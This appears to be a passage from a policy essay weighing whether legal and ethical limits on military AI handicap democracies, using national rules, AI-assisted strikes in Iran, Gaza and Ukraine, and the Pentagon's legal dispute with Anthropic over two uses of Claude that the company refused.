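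Congress can set rules that the Pentagon cannot undo, usually through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. So far it has mostly asked for information. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the act for fiscal year 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The fiscal year 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. The fiscal year 2026 act adds a written notice within 30 days of each waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. These requirements don't prevent waivers, and the Pentagon need not send another notice if a waiver lasts longer than planned.

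The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems against a common standard, but the standard is not due until June 2027 and the assessments not until January 2028. Systems with fewer than 500 users a year do not count as major, which could leave out the most powerful ones. Another provision closely resembles the handicap objection. When the Pentagon sets security requirements for AI contractors, it must weigh the disadvantage of "slowing down" development against the benefit of reducing risks such as tampering by an enemy.

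In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed firmer rules in its draft of the 2027 act. The draft would write the standard of human judgement and the senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also flatly forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not forbid using AI to help choose nuclear targets.

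The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which Democrats had largely written. These senators evidently thought the military could meet the conditions and still adopt autonomy quickly. But the draft would give much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut by two-thirds. If testing is compulsory and few people are left to do it, weapons will be delayed.

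The draft from the House Armed Services Committee would only require the Pentagon to update its policy within a year and preserve human command responsibility in the update. The final act may differ from both drafts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December and has no legal force until Congress passes it and the president signs it.

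### Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extensive duties on civilian developers and almost none on armies. Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private company. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force.

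If a government also uses a military system for policing, the EU AI Act applies to the policing. The Act forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child or preventing a terrorist attack, and even then they normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority. This limit is binding but has little to do with deterring Russia. The Act might still indirectly slow European armies' adoption of AI, because a start-up that sells one product to both hospitals and armies must meet the rules for its civilian customers and may have less money and time left for the military version.

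The EU regulation that created the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research, bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without the possibility of meaningful human control. It makes an exception for defensive countermeasures. The European Commission enforces the rule by refusing funding, so a member state can still develop such a weapon at its own expense.

France has said that it will not use fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee supported that position, but accepted weapons that make some lethal decisions within limits set by a human commander. The British defence ministry's 2022 policy rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's. The French and British positions are both ministry policies,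 which a later government could change.

In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI, including lawfulness, reliability and human responsibility. The alliance can't punish a member that ignores them. The principles have more practical effect when allies decide which systems to buy or operate together.

### China

China has publicly called for restraint in military AI. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2021 position paper, it urged states not to use AI to seek absolute military superiority and called for weapons to stay under human control.

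The catch is in the definition. A working paper that China submitted to those talks in 2022 describes an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon by five characteristics:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets;
- it can learn by itself and expand its abilities beyond what people expected.

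Together, the definition's criteria describe a weapon that no rational commander would order. Weapons that kill indiscriminately are already illegal. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) concluded that an earlier version of the definition would probably not have constrained China even if every other state had accepted it. They also doubted that Beijing's stated concern for human dignity was sincere.

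In the United States, a drone that hunts tanks on its own but has an off switch would normally need two rounds of senior approval, because the directive counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can stop it. Under China's paper, a weapon is "acceptable" if people can suspend it at any time and it follows the law of war, however autonomous it is otherwise. The US text is stricter here, as the handicap objection claims. The Chinese papers are also unenforced, and they set out a negotiating position rather than orders for Chinese officers.

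China's National Defence Law places the armed forces under the leadership of the Communist Party, and political commissars share authority with commanders in their units. This arrangement is meant to keep the army loyal and offers foreign civilians no protection, but it could still discourage the army from handing decisions to machines. Morgan and colleagues thought that Chinese and Russian leaders might worry even more than other leaders about weapons that behave unpredictably or that an enemy can hack, because both political systems stress centralised control.

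Party control differs from a legal limit because the leader it protects can relax it. If Xi Jinping decided that the party could control autonomous weapons well enough, no court or legislature would stop him from adopting them. But the same concern for control might speed up their adoption, because machines that reliably follow orders could appeal to a ruler who distrusts his generals.

### Russia

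Russia has written fewer limits than the others. In 2022 its defence ministry adopted a concept for developing and using AI-enabled weapons. Under it, humans remain responsible for these weapons and existing international law applies to them. The ministry wrote and applies the concept itself, and no independent body in Russia can make the ministry comply.

At the UN, Russian diplomats argue that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes. In December 2023 Russia was one of four states to vote against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly called for a report on states' views.

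American policy on military AI rules is closer to Russia's than the handicap objection implies. Morgan and colleagues found in 2018 that the United States, Britain and Russia all opposed new international rules that might slow military AI. The United States has since promoted voluntary declarations, while Russia has mostly rejected even those.

### How unequal the rules are

| Rule | What it does | Who enforces it | Binding limit? |
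|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Forbids unlawful attacks with any weapon | Mainly each state's own courts and commanders | Yes, but more so in democracies |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Sets conditions | The Pentagon | Perhaps, for some new attack weapons |
| US strategy of January 2026 | Orders faster adoption and fewer limits | The Pentagon | No |
| US defence acts, 2024 to 2026 | Require reports, notices and assessments | Congress | No |
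| EU AI Act | Excludes armies; restricts police | National authorities and courts | On police only |
| European Defence Fund rules | Forbid some funding | The European Commission | On EU money only |
| French and British policies | Rule out some autonomous weapons | Each defence ministry | Perhaps, while the policy lasts |
| NATO principles | Advise | Each member | No |
| Chinese position papers | Propose a narrow ban | Nobody | No |
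| Party control in China | Sets conditions on command | The Party | Possibly |
| Russian defence ministry concept | Advises | The ministry | No |

The written rules do favour the autocracies, but not by enough to support the objection. American officials must justify some weapons to reviewers and to Congress, while Chinese and Russian officials face no public equivalent. Yet no American rule in the table forbids the military from building or using autonomous weapons. Anthropic's two refusals went further than any limit the US government had imposed on itself. Published rules also don't fully show what armies do, because armies keep their detailed rules of engagement secret, and these could be stricter or looser than the public policy.

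The US Air Force commissioned the RAND study by Morgan and colleagues to find out whether ethical or cultural limits gave the United States, China or Russia weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. Between October 2017 and September 2018, the researchers interviewed 29 experts in AI and related fields. They also surveyed about 2,500 people in the United States online and studied Chinese and Russian publications on military AI. They checked classified sources to avoid mistakes about foreign programmes, but used no classified material in the published report.

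They "did not uncover specific exploitable weaknesses" in any of the three countries. They found that China and Russia seemed to lack some American ethical concerns, especially about privacy, but thought both governments genuinely cared about weapons that might malfunction or start an unwanted war, since no leader wants such weapons.

This study is the most direct published test of the objection's premise, but it provides only modest evidence against it, because experts and documents can reveal what people intend and believe but not which army would win. It was published in March 2020 with a warning that it was already out of date, and the research predates both the full-scale war in Ukraine and armies' access to large language models. The researchers did identify one of the weaknesses that has since caused Washington the most trouble, which is distrust between the government and the technology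 industry. Google had recently withdrawn from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and they saw this as a sign of that distrust.

Survey respondents generally wanted a person to authorise lethal attacks, but they were more willing to accept autonomous weapons that kill people if American forces were losing a battle, particularly against an enemy using such weapons. A limit that a country would drop in an emergency is little disadvantage in a long war, but it could be a much greater one in the opening days if the country had never built the weapons it needed. Morgan and colleagues recommended preparing for this by building some systems that could operate with full autonomy when necessary, while requiring a human to authorise each use of lethal force in most situations.

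## Human approval and testing in recent wars

Armies have recently used AI to find targets in Iran and Gaza and to steer drones in Ukraine. These wars offer some evidence on whether human approval, legal review and testing slow a military down. Written rules list the checks officers must make before using a weapon, but not how long those checks take. Most of the evidence from the wars comes from the combatants, and much remains secret.

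### What an approval costs in time

Suppose an army needs 60 minutes to find a target, identify it, choose a weapon and strike. If an officer takes two more minutes to approve the attack, the process takes about 3 per cent longer. If AI cuts the other steps to ten minutes, the same approval adds 20 per cent. If a missile will hit in 30 seconds, a two-minute approval would come too late to intercept it.

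The delay also matters more if the target can move. A barracks will still be there two minutes later, but a missile launcher that drives away ten minutes after someone spots it will escape if approval lengthens a nine-minute cycle to eleven.

Approval need not reduce the number of strikes if an army has enough officers to check different targets at the same time. Checking 1,000 targets for two minutes each takes about 33 hours of work, which five officers could finish in one eight-hour shift. A more serious check of 20 minutes per target would take 42 officers working the same shift.

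### The air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). The first day's total was ten times what had been possible before the Maven Smart System, by the estimate in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

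Maven, a software platform built by the data company Palantir, puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map. The version at US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A user can select the box, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach, order the strike and watch the result. Anthropic's model Claude handled language tasks on the platform, such as answering analysts' questions in plain English. The Pentagon has since ordered Claude out of its systems.

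Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. He also said that AI could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Both can be true if most of the old delay came before anyone made a decision. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. At that ratio, software that did all the gathering almost instantly would make the work about 33 times faster without reducing the time people spend on analysis. CSIS adds that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army headquarters using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

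Faster warnings also protected American crews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with getting threat warnings to cockpits in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes, according to The Washington Institute. A rule that an officer must approve each strike would not take away this advantage, because it would not apply to warnings.

The campaign shows that an army can keep a human approval step and still strike very quickly. How much faster the army would have been without that step is unknown, because nobody fought the same war under different rules. Israeli help and Iran's weakness in the air also contributed to the pace. Small delays might do more harm against a stronger opponent.

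### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children; Iranian state media gave a higher toll. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the account below relies mainly on unnamed officials.

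American databases listed the site as part of a military compound. By 2017, walls separated the school from the compound, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main database. Staff had used Maven to cut vetting from hours to minutes. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no official with that role reviewed the site.

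CNN's sources also said that senior officers bypassed alerts about severely out-of-date intelligence for "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Bloomberg's sources, by contrast, said that some staff had expected Maven to flag the old data and that it had not. The two groups of sources may have meant different systems, and only the unpublished report could settle it.

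People disagree about how much to blame the software. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said the early speculation about AI was wrong, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Both accounts could be right, since a program that uses a bad database will recommend bad targets. Palantir denied responsibility for the underlying data. In either case, human approval did not prevent the error, because an officer who relies on the same false record as the software will probably make the same mistake.

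A better check would have taken little time. Someone with a recent photograph would probably have noticed the playground within 20 minutes. The school could not move, and Washington chose when the war began. Commanders could reply that they had only days to prepare a very large attack and that postponing it might have lost them the advantage of surprise. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. But a short deadline is a reason to assign more people to checking, and the Pentagon had done the reverse. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon ended its civilian-harm programme in 2025 and lowered the rank needed to authorise lethal force.

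The direct military loss from the mistake was small, at two missiles in a campaign of 13,000 targets, but the legal and political consequences were greater. A UN fact-finding mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack that resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have argued this more convincingly. More than 120 members of Congress demanded an explanation.

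Two remedies would hardly have delayed a strike. One is to check targets with AI, which can make checks easier as well as attacks faster. After Minab, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features in AI tools, "so they don't get them". The other remedy is to learn from errors. Central Command shared what investigators had learned with only a handful of officers, Cohen reported, although commanders still bombing Iran could have used it.

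### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Israel used two AI targeting systems in its war against Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza. Gospel recommended buildings to bomb, and Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Both draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from six intelligence officers. They said the AI system Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. A sample had shown that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military denied that Lavender was a list of people to attack. It said the system was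 a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers were right, this approval took almost no time and achieved very little. Checking the whole list at 20 seconds a name would take about 206 hours. One person in ten on it, or 3,700 people, would be there by mistake. Spending ten minutes on each name would take about 6,200 hours, or 770 eight-hour shifts. An army that had just called up some 300,000 reservists could have spared the hours, although finding enough trained analysts would have been harder.

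Gaza and Minab suggest that armies with human approval may have fought quickly because the approval was superficial. This complicates the common use of their speed as a reply to the handicap objection. A check thorough enough to catch errors needs time or staff, and anyone who wants one should take that into account.

### More strikes and better results

Faster targeting helps a country only if the extra strikes bring it closer to its goals. Admiral Cooper said that the United States achieved its military objectives in Iran in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's power to threaten the region. But O'Connor wrote that by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and that in November Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, told O'Connor that leaders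 had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

This weakens the claim that speed decides wars, at least when the enemy can survive the first strikes. Speed could still decide a battle between fleets, because the side that finds the other first may sink it. Slower strikes might also have left the United States worse off in Iran.

Somalia allows a rough before-and-after comparison. American forces began using Project Maven's image recognition there in December 2017, eight months after the Pentagon set up the project. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined records kept by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes in the two years before and 153 in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Deaths per strike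 rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, but most of the increase in deaths came from the additional strikes.

The records do not show that AI caused any of this. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had exempted parts of Somalia from a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would hurt no civilians, and the Pentagon still keeps secret which strikes Maven aided. Strikes more than doubled after the exemption, so the old rule may well have held the military back, as the objection claims. But al-Shabaab, the insurgent group the strikes targeted, was still fighting years later.

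### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia both use small attack drones with *terminal guidance*. A pilot flies the drone towards a vehicle, marks it on a screen and lets software steer the last few hundred metres. This is meant to defeat jamming, which tends to cut the radio link as the drone gets close. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the middle of those ranges, destroying a target takes one or two drones instead of about seven.

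A ban on all autonomy in weapons would rule out terminal guidance, but a rule that a person must choose the target would not, because the pilot chooses before the software takes over. A more difficult case is a rule that operators must be able to stop a weapon until it hits. That could make terminal guidance useless under jamming, which is when soldiers need it. The US Senate committee's draft rule on stopping weapons would therefore need careful wording.

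Reliability has been a bigger problem than law for weapons that find their own targets. Air Force Times reported that, according to Matviyuk, a developer at the Ukrainian firm Aero Center, automatic targeting caught less than half of targets because the rest were camouflaged. It also cited Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may do considerably better. Aero Center and the other Ukrainian drone companies interviewed for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) left the final decision to strike to a person. These firms are helping to fight for their country's survival, so they would have a strong reason to drop human approval if it were losing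 them battles.

Russia has fewer written limits, and in 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said a new Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets itself. But one of Russia's most effective answers to jamming, used from 2024, was to control drones through a thin fibre-optic cable, which required no AI. The pilot kept control until impact, and there was no radio signal to jam. Ukraine copied the idea. Both armies also depend on imported electronics, many of them Chinese, and relaxing a rule on human approval would not increase the supply.

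### Delays that the rules did not cause

American auditors have documented many reasons why the Pentagon adopts AI slowly. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the department's plan to connect every service's sensors and commanders in one network. According to CSIS, the GAO found duplicated effort, restrictive data rules, little awareness of lessons from experiments, and no framework to guide the work. The data rules limit who may see information, but they have little to do with human control of weapons.

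GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) studied how Defense and other departments buy AI. Officials had trouble finding technical experts to judge vendors' proposals and estimating what systems would cost. The agencies did not regularly share what they had learned. Army officials mentioned proposed licence fees of about $300,000 per vehicle per year for the AI in a planned combat vehicle, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Licences for 1,000 vehicles would then cost about $300 million a year.

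The Pentagon's research office estimates that it knows of only 70 to 80 per cent of what the services are developing in fields such as AI and hypersonic weapons, The Washington Times (2026) reported. These problems extend beyond AI. Since 1990 the department's costliest weapons programmes have wasted billions of dollars and often failed to deliver anything usable, according to GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026).

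These audits weaken the handicap objection but do not rule it out. They covered purchasing and did not measure how long approval or legal review takes in combat. GAO's study of AI buying also lists testing and contract requirements among the difficulties, so removing some checks might speed up some purchases. Maven's history suggests that the checks were not the main cause of delay. The software reached war zones within months of the programme's start, but eight years later, in March 2026, the deputy defence secretary still had to order that the platform become a formal programme in the budget.

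### When there are only seconds

Speed matters most in defence against missiles, so the Pentagon exempts supervised base and ship defences from its senior review of autonomous weapons. The Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. A person switches it to automatic beforehand and can switch it off again. That person therefore approves firing at a type of threat for a period of time and doesn't have to approve each shot.

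Requiring a human decision for every shot might not prevent mistakes. In 1988, with no AI involved, the overwhelmed crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner during a clash in the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew, expecting American retaliation, mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile as it left Tehran. The operator, who had about ten seconds to decide according to an Iranian general, could not reach his superiors and fired without permission, killing all 176 people on board. Such errors harm autocracies too, and this one led to protests in Iran and a dispute with the other countries whose citizens were killed.

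Automatic fire can hit friendly forces. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Besides killing people, friendly fire of this kind weakens a military by destroying aircraft and making pilots afraid of their own side's defences.

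The danger of automatic fire also depends on the target. Destroying an incoming missile gives the enemy little reason to escalate. Automatically firing back at the ship that launched it could start a war over a false alarm, so a human decision is worth much more there, even if it delays the response by a minute.

Safety in interception has to come mostly from testing and from rules about when to switch on automatic fire. Testing takes months, during which the soldiers the system is meant to protect must do without it. During a war, it can make sense to field a partly tested interceptor over open sea, where there is little else to hit, but the same interceptor would need far more testing before being used beside a busy airport.

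## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over two refused uses

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented example of a company refusing certain uses of its AI. It produced emails, memos, sworn statements and two conflicting court rulings, which give some idea of what the armed forces lost because of the refusal and what the government lost by dropping Anthropic as a supplier.

### From supplier to supply-chain risk

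American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, through other companies' platforms. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic received a top-secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

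Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. Analysts could use Claude on foreign intelligence, and operators could use it for offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", and both bans were in place when the department vetted and hired the company.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then exchanged draft wording for three months.

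Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to the armed forces by declaring it a supply-chain risk, or he might treat it as indispensable to them by invoking the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply what national defence requires.

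Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to do so. Hegseth announced that any company that did business with the military was barred from doing any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

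### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. The first, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. An American company with unwelcome contract terms fits the second description more easily than the first, though the judges disagreed about whether it fits the second.

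Lin heard the Section 3252 case in San Francisco. On 26 March she suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under that law. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, who feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot view, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

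That left distrust. In his memo, Michael attributed it partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin concluded that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the case under the 2018 act. On 8 April it declined to suspend that designation while the case was pending. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

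Judge Gregory Katsas gave three main reasons in the majority opinion: Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a recent disagreement over its use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that it would perform when needed. Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He thought the refused contract term was the real cause, because the department had kept hiring Anthropic while the company campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025.

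Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the 2018 act against "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. She therefore concluded that the law did not cover the company. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, which seems to be a mistake.) The majority held that "manipulate" implies no bad motive and that Anthropic's reasons for its actions do not matter. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary even though the legislative history pointed to a different kind of threat.

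On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. Under the two current rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it may not stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic outside that work.

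The judges did not have to decide whether the two refused uses would matter in a war with China. They also agreed on more than the headlines suggest. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free" to choose another AI vendor, but she objected to everything it did beyond that.

### What the two refusals blocked

Government lawyers had good reason to name an operation that the two bans had stopped, but they did not name one. The closest example they gave was an incident in which an Anthropic executive asked another military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Michael took this as questioning whether the use was proper. Lin noted that the executive might have been worried about reliability, legality or something else, and that Michael named nothing Anthropic had done to stop the operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

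Katsas took the same incident more seriously, and he had a point. A commander who doubts that a tool will be available has to keep a substitute ready, which takes money and staff even if the tool never fails. But talking to the supplier can settle such a doubt, as it apparently did here.

The air campaign against Iran began the day after Hegseth's deadline, while Claude was still part of the Maven targeting platform. People approved the strikes, so neither ban prevented Claude's use.

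NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. Anthropic said that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously. If both statements were true, the ban on autonomous weapons did not block any actual use in February 2026.

Both sides nevertheless thought the clause worth a public fight, presumably because they were bargaining over how Claude could be used in later years. The Pentagon had reason to worry, since models improve quickly and the ban might begin to matter only after engineers had built a headquarters' software around Claude. Anthropic's objection that the technology is unreliable is also temporary. Amodei said some uses were beyond what "today's technology" could safely do, which suggests the company ought to reconsider once the technology is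 good enough.

By contrast, better models would worsen the surveillance problem that Anthropic raised. In an email to Michael, Amodei wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". The surveillance ban is also more likely to have restricted something officials wanted to do, because they could sincerely deny any plan for mass surveillance and still want to search location records that they had lawfully bought. The Anthropic litigation offers almost no evidence on whether losing such searches would weaken the country against a foreign rival.

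### How quickly rivals stepped in

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Michael later said that Google and xAI had also accepted the department's terms. The Pentagon therefore almost immediately found other suppliers willing to grant the permission Anthropic had withheld, as Hegseth had told Amodei it would.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms differed less than the dispute implied. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company's agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and that the department already reflected both principles in law and policy. That may explain why the department could sign. Officials can loosen a limit that restates current policy by revising the policy, whereas Anthropic wanted terms that would hold even if the policy changed. OpenAI also spoke of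 a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press.

Replacing a model takes much longer than signing a contract. The department and its cloud providers run security tests and evaluations on each new Claude model before anyone may use it, and a rival's model presumably needs something similar. Contractors then have to rebuild and recheck any software they designed around the old one. In early March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until the beginning of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, even though he was calling the company a threat to national security.

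Part of the handicap objection holds in this case. A supplier whose product is built into classified systems has power over its customer, and a dispute over two uses can put all its other uses at risk. This is the basis of Thayer's complaint about vendors that embed themselves and keep a veto. AFPI pressed that complaint in the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court.

The chronology is hard to reconcile with this complaint. Anthropic's two conditions were in its terms from the beginning, and the department later asked to change them. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

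### What the exclusion cost

Suppose a headquarters wants AI for 100 kinds of work, and Claude's terms forbid two of them. It could use Claude for 98 and buy another company's model for the other two, though it would then have the trouble of running two systems. If it excludes Claude altogether, it has to move all 98 to other models, and until it finishes it may do some of them badly or not at all.

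The government answers that nobody can be sure which 98 uses will stay available, because a company that objects to two today may object to a third tomorrow, possibly in the middle of a military campaign. This fear is reasonable, but the government could have addressed it with less drastic measures, such as requiring a long notice period, keeping a tested reserve model or letting the contract expire. Both laws allow an exclusion only when "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the government's files about which of these measures it had considered.

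Trump's order affected agencies far beyond the military. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs ended or suspended their use of Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court about terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and "workflows thrown into disarray". Some of their members had to re-engineer products to keep their military contracts. No one has published a total cost for the disruption, which Lin's injunction in late March cut short. Some of the disruption was minor. One of Anthropic's partners moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model, apparently without much difficulty.

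Anthropic forecast that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It had an interest in a high figure, and government lawyers pointed to its rapid growth that spring, though the injunction was protecting it by then. Anthropic's losses would harm the armed forces only if they slowed the development of models the forces would have used or discouraged other companies from selling to the military.

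The government soon made exceptions. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it was releasing first for defensive cybersecurity. Lin cited press reports that the National Security Agency, part of the department that had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, had begun to deploy it. Later in April Amodei discussed further collaboration with senior White House officials. The Air Force reversed an order to remove Anthropic's products, though it could have done so because of the court's injunction as much as any military need. Government lawyers also told Lin that the designation under Section 3252 would not stop contractors from using Claude to write software for national security systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The government probably would not have allowed this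 if it had really expected sabotage.

Lin read the interest in Mythos as proof that the fear was not genuine. But officials may have distrusted Anthropic and wanted Mythos anyway, because they thought no other company had anything as good. If so, the episode gives the handicap objection some support, since it suggests that the most advanced models lack close substitutes. A refusal by the only supplier of the best model could handicap a government badly, even though a refusal by one of four similar suppliers does little harm.

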